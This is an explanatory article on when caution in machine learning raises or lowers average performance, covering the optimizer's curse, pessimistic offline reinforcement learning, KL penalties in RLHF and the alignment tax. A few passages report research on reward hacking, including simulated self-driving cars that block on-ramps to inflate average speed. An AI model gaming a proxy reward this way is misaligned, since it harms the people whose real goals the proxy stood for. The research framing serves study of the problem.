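# When conservatism raises average performance and when it costs performance

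## What do conservatism, average performance and alignment tax mean?

In machine learning, conservatism means any rule that makes a learner or controller avoid options whose outcome is uncertain, or stay near familiar behaviour. A treatment planner that recommends only the doses doctors have often prescribed is conservative. So is a chatbot whose training penalises it for drifting from an earlier version of itself. Engineers usually adopt such rules for safety and expect them to lower average performance, which is a system's mean score across all the situations it meets. But in some experiments on learning from records, on control and on fine-tuning language models, the cautious system had both a higher average and a better worst outcome.

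On its face that is impossible. A constraint removes options, and the best member of a smaller set cannot beat the best member of the larger set that contains it. Write $f(\pi)$ for the average performance of a way of behaving $\pi$, $\Pi$ for all the ways available, and $C$ for those that the constraint permits. Then

$$\max_{\pi \in C} f(\pi) \le \max_{\pi \in \Pi} f(\pi).$$

The inequality has no exceptions, but it concerns $f$, and a learning system rarely has access to $f$. It has an estimate $\hat f$ computed from limited data, or a substitute score used because the real goal was hard to measure. The system picks the option with the highest $\hat f$, and people then judge the result by $f$. The constraint can lower the best attainable $\hat f$ but never raise it, yet the option chosen under the constraint may have a higher or lower $f$ than the one chosen without it. The top-ranked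 estimate tends to be too high, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. If the options with the most inflated estimates lie mostly outside $C$, removing them raises the true average. Where $\hat f$ and $f$ coincide and the search for the maximum succeeds, a cautious system can at best match an unconstrained one.

### Policies, rewards and fixed records

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. A reward is a number that scores what happens. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat: the situation is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. Its usual measure of average performance is the expected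 return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot run new trials. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real-life problems are of this kind because trials are so often unsafe, illegal or costly. The policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy. In records from an intensive care unit, for example, it is the way the doctors chose treatments.

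Suppose the records hold thousands of patients on a standard dose, 80% of whom recovered, and three patients on a double dose, all of whom recovered. A learner that takes these averages at face value doubles everyone's dose. This causes distribution shift, which means the new policy leads to situations and actions that differ from those in the data, where the learner's estimates are least reliable. How much this matters depends on coverage, or how well the data include what a good policy would do. Yin and colleagues list several conditions for learning the best achievable value. The weakest requires only that the records include every situation and action that one optimal policy would visit. The strongest requires that every reachable combination of situation and action have some chance of appearing in the records.

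*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can fail catastrophically when trained on fixed data, because wrong value estimates lead the policy into states outside the dataset. Pure imitation of the data largely avoids this problem but often cannot beat the behaviour policy (the one that produced the data), which is a poor result if the people recorded were not experts. Most offline methods therefore try to improve on the behaviour policy under some restraint.

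### Rewards that stand in for something else

With language models, the data may be plentiful but the reward may be wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, and fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The policy here is the language model, the situation is the prompt, and the action is the whole answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution.

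A reward model's score is a proxy reward, and the outcome people want is the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy rises and the true reward falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The paper proves that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a goal.

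*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy more loosely, as a reward that only has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, the true reward is short commuting times and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary human driving. A policy that optimises speed alone learns to have self-driving cars block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely, but the cars on the ramps never finish their commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their behaviour had not shown that average speed could be high while some commutes never ended.

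This gives a reason to stay near the starting point. In RLHF the starting point is the reference model, usually the model after instruction training, and the standard restraint is a KL penalty. The training objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answer and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The charge is heavy when the new model puts much probability on answers that the reference model considered unlikely. A larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. In RLVR, Lambert reports, many developers dropped the penalty, partly because training runs grew longer and partly because a checked answer is harder to over-optimise than a learned score. That fits the reasoning above, since there is less to gain from restraint when the proxy is close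 to the truth.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Claims that a method improves the worst case can refer to quite different things. One is the worst plausible model of the world. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes the usual robust formulation: list every model $M$ of the environment that is compatible with what is known, and choose the policy whose expected return is best in the least favourable of them,

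$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} J_M(\pi).$$

The uncertainty here is epistemic, which means it comes from ignorance and shrinks with more data. The formula still averages over outcomes within each model, so it adds no extra penalty for the risk of bad luck in a single run.

"Worst case" can also mean the worst disturbance or attack, such as a gust of wind, a faulty sensor or an opponent who alters the inputs. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives the standard form, in which the agent maximises its return under the most damaging perturbation in a permitted set. The max-min mathematics is the same as for an uncertain model, but more data can settle which model of an aircraft is right, while it cannot prevent gusts of wind. Engineers contrast performance under such disturbances with nominal performance, which is performance under the conditions the designer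 expected.

The remaining sense concerns the bad end of a distribution of real outcomes, meaning the worst runs or the worst-served people. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. Even a perfect model of the disease would not remove this variation, which statisticians call aleatoric. A common measure of the bad end is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of runs, such as the worst tenth. Rigter showed that several policies can tie for the best conditional value at risk in the same problem, and built an algorithm that picks the one with the highest average performance. A planner that settles for any of the tied policies may give up average performance without improving its conditional value at risk.

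For classifiers, the corresponding measure is worst-case group accuracy, which *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) defines as the lowest accuracy a model achieves on any group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports an early case in which this accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points, on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. The method combined minimising the loss of the worst group with stronger regularisation (a heavier penalty on large weights, or stopping training early). Minimising that loss did not help by itself, because large networks fitted every training example perfectly, so no group in the training data still performed badly.

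A gain in one of these senses is not evidence of a gain in another. For example, a controller that withstands gusts may be based on a badly wrong model of the aircraft, and a policy with high expected return under every plausible model may still seriously harm one patient in twenty.

### Three kinds of caution

Methods also differ in how they make a system careful. Pessimism lowers an option's estimated value more when the estimate is more uncertain. Its simplest form is the lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a margin. In the hospital example, the margin might be 1 point for the standard dose, which thousands of patients received, and 40 points for the double dose, which three received. The standard dose then drops from 80 to 79 and the double dose from 100 to 60, so the standard dose ranks higher. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline algorithm, takes a related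 approach by adding a training term that lowers the values of actions missing from the data.

Staying near known behaviour needs no estimate of uncertainty. A policy constraint keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, and the KL penalty keeps a language model close to its reference model. The hospital's learner would keep the standard dose simply because doctors nearly always gave it. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) points out that many such algorithms must first reconstruct the behaviour policy from the data, which is often hard to do accurately. Unlike a pessimistic margin, which shrinks as evidence accumulates, a constraint penalises every departure, including one that ample evidence supports.

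The remaining approach is to train against an adversary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this as a two-player game in which one agent learns to drive while another learns to disturb it as much as possible. In RAMBO, an offline algorithm from Rigter's thesis, the adversary is the learned model of the environment, which is trained to predict poor outcomes for actions that the data do not cover. Such a model would predict a poor outcome for the double dose, as if the three recoveries had been luck.

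These categories overlap, since RAMBO uses an adversary to achieve pessimism, and other authors group the methods differently. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) sorts offline methods into policy constraints, pessimistic value functions and model-based methods, which learn the environment's dynamics and remain exposed to distribution shift. Some driving systems combine two forms of caution by handing control to a stable baseline policy whenever the learned policy's uncertainty is high. In the hospital example, all the methods choose the standard dose, even if the double dose is better.

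### The alignment tax and its baseline

For language models the debate about the price of caution has its own term. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, a conference talk, used "alignment tax" for the cost of insisting on AI systems aligned with human values. The sense was broad and could take in money and delay. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) still counts the complexity of implementing a safety technique along with any loss of capability. Experimenters use a narrower meaning, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write as a subtraction:

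$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the model after it. Generalised slightly, the tax is the score without the measure minus the score with it. A negative tax is a gain, and researchers at Anthropic were already writing of "alignment bonuses" in 2022, when RLHF improved some test scores of their larger models and lowered those of their smaller ones.

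The formula does not specify which model counts as "without the measure" or which score counts as performance. An invented example shows how much these choices affect the tax. Developers optimise a starting model against a reward model in two separate runs, one with a KL penalty and one without. The tax in each row is that row's score minus the penalised model's score.

| Model | Proxy score | Tax by proxy | True score | Tax by true score |
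|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | −30 | 60 | +5 |
| Optimised without penalty | 90 | +20 | 45 | −10 |
| Optimised with penalty | 70 | | 55 | |

The penalised model's true score is 5 points lower than the starting model's and 10 points higher than the freely optimised model's. Its proxy score is higher than the starting model's and lower than the freely optimised model's. Someone deciding whether to run this training at all should compare the penalised model with the starting model and, given the 5-point loss, leave the starting model as it is. The 10-point gain matters to someone already committed to optimising the reward model, who should include the penalty.

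The same happens in real experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that put the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. With a KL penalty on the policy's actions, at the best of several strengths, the median true reward was −73.4 (in thousands). The base policy scored −72.6, a policy trained on the proxy without a penalty scored −599.0, and a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −43.4. The tax is 0.8, −525.6 or 30.0, depending on which of these is the baseline. The 0.8 is well within the variation between training runs. The last baseline is a ceiling on performance, since nobody would use a proxy if the true reward were available for training.

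Language-model studies also differ in their baselines. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares a safety-aligned model with an unaligned counterpart in each language, so that a model's general weakness in a language is not mistaken for an effect of alignment. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) distinguishes the forgetting caused by the first round of alignment from the conflicts between goals that arise when developers train an already aligned model further. The distinction applies to Sun and colleagues, whose formula starts from a pre-trained model but whose experiments start from the "Instruct" versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) adds to the plain subtraction the requirement that capability loss be measured from a stated starting point to a fixed level of safety. Otherwise,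 a method that barely changes the model will appear to have a low alignment tax because it has achieved little.

The measured alignment tax can depend on the choice of tests, even when nobody disputes the baseline. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compares two settings of an alignment adapter, a small added component, on four benchmarks. At the stronger setting, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 56.4 to 61.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and fell from 82.2 to 65.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper calls the loss of reasoning ability slight, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of almost 17 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over all four benchmarks rose by 1.3 points, a negative tax, but the average without TruthfulQA fell by half a point.

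## How can a cautious choice have the higher average?

When a learner ranks options by estimated value, part of the top option's lead is usually due to estimation error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Anyone who picks that project should therefore expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. This gap comes entirely from selecting the project with the highest error.

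The effect weakens as the projects' true values move apart, though more slowly than the original article reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the original figures to a faulty simulation. When the true values differ by 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published, and the analyst finds the best project 73% of the time. When they differ by 3, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and that rate rises to 98%.

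A choice can disappoint even when no better one was available, as when three projects are all worth 0. Lowering all three estimates by the same amount would make the forecast more accurate but leave the ranking unchanged. Caution can change the choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others, because the unreliable ones produce most of the large overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* proposes a Bayesian remedy in which the analyst combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls the least reliable estimates furthest towards that expectation.

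### One good action and a hundred worthless ones

A small example shows how large the effect on the average can be. One action is worth 1, and the learner knows this exactly. A hundred other actions are worth 0, but the learner has only an estimate of each, with a Gaussian (bell-curve) error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the hundred estimates is about 2.5 on average. A learner that trusts its estimates therefore expects a reward of about 2.5 but almost always receives 0, because it picks the good action only if all hundred estimates fall below 1, which happens about three times in a hundred million.

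Now suppose the learner subtracts $k$ standard errors from each estimate, where a standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error. The good action's estimate has no error, so it stays at 1. A worthless action is chosen only if its original estimate exceeds $1+k$, so the chance of choosing correctly is $\Phi(1+k)^{100}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. This chance is also the average reward, because the good action has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0.

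| Standard errors subtracted | Estimate a worthless action needs to win | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00000003 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.997 |

With a margin of three standard errors, the learner picks the good action about 99.7% of the time. A margin of one standard error helps little, because an error above 2 is very likely among a hundred estimates. The required margin grows slowly with the number of actions. With a million worthless actions, a margin of three standard errors would almost always fail, and a margin of five would succeed 99.9% of the time.

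A Bayesian learner with a sensible prior would make the same choice. If it expected the uncertain actions to be worth 0, give or take 0.5, it would shrink an estimate of 2.5 to 0.5 and keep the good action. Pessimism requires only a measure of each estimate's error, not a prior, but it marks down every uncertain option. The same margin would have lowered the average if the uncertain actions had been the good ones.

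### Why overestimates cost more than underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, gave a general form of this reasoning. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its estimate. Let $x^*$ be the best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate. For any option $x$ at all, the loss from choosing $\hat x$ splits into four differences:

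$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)=[f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]+[\hat f(x)-\hat f(\hat x)]+[\hat f(\hat x)-f(\hat x)].$$

The difference between two estimates, $\hat f(x)-\hat f(\hat x)$, cannot be positive, because $\hat x$ has the highest estimate. The final difference is the overestimate of the chosen option, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate anywhere. Since $x$ was arbitrary, the bound can use whichever $x$ makes it smallest:

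$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\le \inf_x\big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\big)+\sup_x\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big).$$

Here $\inf$ means the lowest value over all options and $\sup$ the highest. Underestimation, $f(x)-\hat f(x)$, matters only for the most favourable option. If one good option has a fair estimate, the learner can underrate all the others without harm. For overestimation, the bound uses the largest error over all options, because a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice. In the example above, the infimum is at most 0 because the learner knows the good action's value, while the supremum averages about 2.5. The actual loss is 1. Subtracting three standard errors usually reduces the supremum to 0. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the loss equals it.

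Buckman and colleagues then applied the inequality to learning from a fixed dataset, where the options are policies. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the uncertainty about policy $\pi$, a margin that with high probability exceeds the error in its estimated value. Let $g(\pi)=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$ be the amount by which its expected return falls short of the best. A naive algorithm takes the data at face value, and its loss satisfies

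$$\text{loss}\le\inf_\pi\big[g(\pi)+\mu(\pi)\big]+\sup_\pi\mu(\pi).$$

A pessimistic algorithm subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the uncertainty, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Its loss satisfies

$$\text{loss}\le\inf_\pi\big[g(\pi)+(1+\alpha)\mu(\pi)\big]+(1-\alpha)\sup_\pi\mu(\pi).$$

Suppose the uncertainty is 0.1 for the best policy and 5 for the least familiar one. If we use the best policy in the infimum, the naive guarantee is 5.1. The guarantee is 2.65 with $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.2 with $\alpha=1$. Full pessimism doubles the term for uncertainty about the best policy and removes the term for uncertainty about the rest.

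Buckman and colleagues add that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the two extremes. That can be true of actual performance, because the real loss may be far below the upper bound that the guarantee provides. But it does not follow from the guarantee itself, which never worsens as $\alpha$ rises. Each increase in $\alpha$ lowers the supremum by at least as much as it raises the infimum, because no policy is more uncertain than the most uncertain one.

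Buckman and colleagues concede that their ceiling is loose in some environments, but they argue that naive algorithms will come close to it on most real tasks, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data cover too little to evaluate most policies well. A grid of 64 squares with four possible moves on each, for example, has $4^{64}$ deterministic policies, or about $3\times10^{38}$, and a learner can find out about only a small part of them from any dataset. A naive algorithm will overestimate many unfamiliar policies and select one of them, which will probably be bad because good policies are rare. This argument assumes that good policies are as rare among the overestimated ones as elsewhere, and it fails where the unfamiliar options are mostly good.

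Their illustration has 1,000 actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The best action gives 1 on 99% of tries, and the data contain 10,000 tries of it. Each of the others gives 1 on 1% of tries, and the data contain one try of each. With probability above 99.99%, at least one bad action succeeded on its only try and so has a perfect record. The best action almost certainly failed at least once in 10,000 tries, so its observed average is lower. The naive learner therefore picks a bad action and gets an average reward of 0.01 instead of 0.99, even though more than 90% of its data come from the best action.

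Lowering every estimate by the same constant would not improve the guarantee, because the supremum would fall and the infimum would rise by that same amount.

In this analysis, policy constraints, which keep the learner near the behaviour policy, are a crude kind of pessimism because they in effect assign the largest possible uncertainty to every departure from the data. Buckman and colleagues conclude that a finer measure of uncertainty is always at least as good in theory. With unlimited data, a pessimistic learner with such a measure approaches the best policy, whereas a constrained learner may never reach it. If the data contain a few expert runs among many random ones, imitation copies the mixture, while the pessimistic learner can still follow the experts. However, Buckman and colleagues held in 2020 that nobody could yet compute a sound measure for neural networks, which left constraints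 as the only option with theoretical support.

### Only uncertainty about the best policy counts

Choosing the best policy itself as the comparison option makes the argument especially short. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, used this version for problems in which each situation calls for a single decision. Write $V(\pi)$ for the true value of a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ for a cautious estimate that is never above it. The learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest cautious estimate, and its loss is

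$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)}_{\text{caution about the best policy}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)}_{\le 0\text{, by the choice of }\hat\pi}+\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\le 0\text{, by pessimism}}.$$

Two of the three terms cannot be positive, so the loss is at most $V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)$. If the cautious estimate is an ordinary estimate minus a margin $m(\pi)$, and the ordinary estimate is off by no more than that margin, the loss is at most $2m(\pi^*)$. Uncertainty about other policies, however large, does not affect this bound. The bound need not hold for a naive learner, because $\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)$ is then the amount by which it overestimates its chosen policy, and choosing the policy with the highest estimate tends to make that amount large.

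More data do not necessarily help the naive learner. Li and colleagues describe a problem in which one action has a reward of 0.99 and many others give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The best action supplies half the records, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. For almost any amount of data, some action has about one expected record. It has at least a 10% chance of appearing exactly once, and half the time that single record is a 1, which is higher than 0.99. As the dataset grows, that action gets more records and a rarer one takes its place. With $A$ actions, this continues until there are about $2^A$ records, or roughly a million for 20 actions. The proof shows that the naive learner loses at least about 0.02 throughout that range, a small loss that does not shrink as data are added. The pessimistic learner's loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where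 $n$ is the number of records.

### Pessimistic value iteration, step by step

When decisions follow one another, an overestimate late in the sequence also distorts earlier choices. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, adapted value iteration, a standard method that plans backwards from the end. Their version handles episodes of $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. It sets the value after the final step to 0 and then repeats the following for $h=H, H-1,\dots,1$:

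1. For every situation $s$ and action $a$, estimate from the data the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows.
2. Compute a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error of that estimate for all situations and actions at once.
3. Subtract the margin from the estimate.
4. Raise negative results to 0, and cap the rest at $H-h+1$, the most that the remaining steps can pay.
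5. In each situation, choose the action with the highest result and use that result as the situation's value at the step before.

Without the subtraction in step 3, this is ordinary value iteration on estimated quantities.

An invented case with two hospital visits shows the effect of subtracting a margin from each estimate. At the first visit, the doctor chooses treatment P, which leads to condition A, or treatment Q, which leads to condition B. All reward comes at the second visit. In condition B, the usual follow-up has an estimated success rate of 0.70, with a margin of 0.05. In condition A, the usual follow-up has an estimate of 0.50 with the same margin, and a rare one has an estimate of 1.00, based on a single patient, with a margin of 0.90. Ordinary value iteration gives A a value of 1.00 and B a value of 0.70, so it chooses P. The pessimistic version lowers the rare follow-up to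 0.10, so A gets 0.45 from the usual follow-up, and B gets 0.65. After a further margin of 0.05 is subtracted for the first visit, P scores 0.40 and Q scores 0.60, so the pessimistic version chooses Q. If the rare follow-up works for 30% of patients and the estimate for B is accurate, the pessimistic plan succeeds 70% of the time and the ordinary plan 30%.

Jin and colleagues divide the loss of such methods into three sources. Optimisation error arises when the learner fails to pick the action with the highest score, and step 5 rules it out. Intrinsic uncertainty is the error in the estimates along the path of the best policy. The third source, spurious correlation, arises because the chosen policy and the errors in its estimated value come from the same data. Unbiased errors would cancel on average if the policy were chosen independently of them, but the learner favours policies whose values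 are overestimated, as in the optimizer's curse.

The margin removes the spurious correlation from the bound. Since the truth lies within $\Gamma_h$ of the estimate, the reduced score is below the truth by an amount between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$. No chosen action can then have an overestimated score. What remains is the underestimation along the best policy's path, and the guarantee is

$$\text{loss}\le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

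The expectation is taken over the situations and actions that the best policy would encounter in the real environment. The theorem requires only that the data come from that environment. The data need not cover everything, and whoever collected them could have chosen actions in any way, even adversarially. If the data don't include what the best policy would encounter, the guarantee still holds, but the margins there are too large for it to be useful.

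To make the margin concrete, Jin and colleagues consider environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$. The margin is then

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over $K$ recorded episodes, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ records how often the data point in each direction of the feature space. If the features merely label each pair of situation and action, the margin reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{1+n}$ for a pair with $n$ records. If the data cover the best policy's path in proportion to $K$, the bound on the loss falls as $1/\sqrt K$, so four times as many episodes roughly halve it. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the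 worst case, apart from factors that depend on $d$ and $H$. Intrinsic uncertainty is thus a limit of the data that a cleverer method cannot remove.

### How much the data must cover

The remaining question is how the loss depends on the quality of the records. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure quality by a single number. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of the best policy's time that goes to situation $s$ and action $a$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ now denote the share of the records that show this pair. The coefficient $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

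$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^*\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

If the best policy produced all the records, $C^*=1$. If some pair appears in the records a tenth as often as the best policy would visit it, $C^*$ is at least 10. A finite $C^*$ is the weakest of the coverage conditions listed earlier, and is called single-policy coverage because it concerns only the best policy. Older analyses required a similar bound for every policy.

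Taking the highest estimate can fail even when $C^*$ is only 1.1 and good data is plentiful. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this with an artificial example in which the best action supplies about 91% of $N$ records and the rest are spread over roughly $N^3$ other actions. With one choice of the proof's constants, the best action always gives a reward of 0.60, and each of the others gives 0.63 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.315. With 500 records there are 125 million actions, and about 45 records come from inferior ones, nearly always a different one each time. About half of those records show a reward of 0.63, so the naive learner almost certainly picks one of these actions and averages 0.285 less than the best action would give. Collecting more data does not help, because the number of actions grows with the number of records.

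The lower confidence bound subtracts the margin

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

from each action's average reward, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $N(a)$ the number of records of action $a$ and $\delta$ the accepted chance that some margin is too small. An action with no records gets an estimate of 0 and a margin of 1. With $\delta=1/N$ and 500 records, the best action's score in the example is about 0.43, and every other action scores below 0. In Buckman and colleagues' example with 1,000 actions, the margin is about 0.03 for the best action and 2.9 for each of the others.

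For a single repeated decision, the expected loss under this rule is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. This follows from the decomposition above, because the loss is at most twice the best action's margin and $C^*$ determines how many records that action is likely to have. The same reasoning works with any other action as the target, so if the data hardly cover the best action, the learner still does nearly as well as the best action that the data do cover.

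When the records come almost entirely from the best policy, the loss can shrink much faster, as $1/N$. The table shows the guarantees that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove for the lower confidence bound. It omits constants, logarithms and factors for task length. $S$ is the number of possible situations.

| Problem | Nearly all records from the best policy | More records from other policies |
|---|---|---|
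| One situation | $\sqrt{1/N}$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ |
| Several unconnected situations | $S/N$ | $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N}$ |
| Situations that follow one another | $S/N$ | $\sqrt{SC^*/N}$ |

"Nearly all" is a strict condition. For unconnected situations, it means $C^*-1$ is at most about $S/N$. With 100 situations and 10,000 records, $C^*$ must be at most about 1.01, and the loss is then on the order of 0.01. At $C^*=2$, the loss is on the order of 0.1. The relative difference grows with the dataset, because cutting the loss to a tenth takes ten times as many records when the loss shrinks as $1/N$ and a hundred times as many when it shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

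The fast rate comes from counting how often the learner errs as well as how much each error lowers performance. If the best action in a situation has far more records than its rivals, its margin is much smaller than theirs, and the learner almost always picks it. The main remaining loss comes from situations where the best action never appears in the records, and their total weight shrinks as $1/N$.

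A single repeated decision is the exception. If the best action makes up more than half the records, copying the most frequent action has an error that falls exponentially with $N$, and no setting of the margin lets the lower confidence bound match this while remaining near-optimal on poorer data. But copying fails once there are several situations. For any $C^*$ between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which its loss is at least $C^*-1$ no matter how many records there are. For unconnected situations, the lower confidence bound achieves the best possible rate at every $C^*$ and does not need $C^*$ as an input. For connected situations, they prove this only when $C^*$ is very close to 1 or clearly above it, and conjecture it for values in between.

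All these guarantees require margins large enough to cover the errors. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) reports that theorists have settled how much data a model-based learner needs when it can list every situation and action in a table. A learner that relies on features needs the right features as well as good coverage. With the wrong features, it can fit a false value function with high confidence, and a margin for random error does not correct that systematic error. Steier finds that such guarantees are largely absent for neural networks of ordinary size.

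## When does theory say that caution stops helping?

In the example of one good action and a hundred worthless ones, caution helps because the uncertain actions are the bad ones. If the values are reversed, the action whose value is known exactly is worth 0, and each of the hundred uncertain actions is worth 1. The errors are the same as before, and the learner again subtracts $k$ standard errors from each estimate. It chooses the worthless action only if all hundred errors fall below $k-1$, so its average reward is $1-\Phi(k-1)^{100}$.

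| Standard errors subtracted | Average reward, original example | Average reward, reversed example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000003 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

A margin of three standard errors does well in both examples, but its success in the reversed one depends on luck. Among a hundred good actions, at least one estimate will probably be two standard errors too high, which is enough for that action to be chosen even after the margin is subtracted. If there were only one uncertain action and it was good, it would be chosen about 2% of the time with the same margin.

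A learner could tell the two cases apart by averaging the hundred uncertain estimates, because the average is about 0 in the original example and about 1 in the reversed one. The usual pessimistic rule scores each action only from its own records, so it does not use this average.

### Optimism, neutrality and pessimism in the worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared a whole family of such rules on a single repeated decision. There are $A$ actions with true values between 0 and 1, and action $i$ has $n_i$ records with an average reward of $\hat\mu_i$. Each rule picks the action with the highest index

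$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives the lower confidence bound, which is the pessimistic rule. With $\alpha=0$, the rule is neutral and uses the averages unadjusted. A positive $\alpha$ gives an upper confidence bound, which favours actions with few records. This kind of optimism is often used when a learner can run new trials, because a wrong guess then produces useful data, but it has no such benefit when the data are fixed.

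Even so, all these rules have the same worst-case guarantee, apart from logarithmic factors. Let $w_i=\sqrt{2\log(A/\delta)/n_i}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every action's average is within $w_i$ of its true value. If $|\alpha|\le\sqrt{2\log(A/\delta)}$, each index is within $w_i$ of the average, and therefore within $2w_i$ of the true value. Picking the highest index then loses at most $4w_{\max}$, whatever the sign of $\alpha$, where $w_{\max}$ is the margin for the action with the fewest records. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a loss below the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of records for any action.

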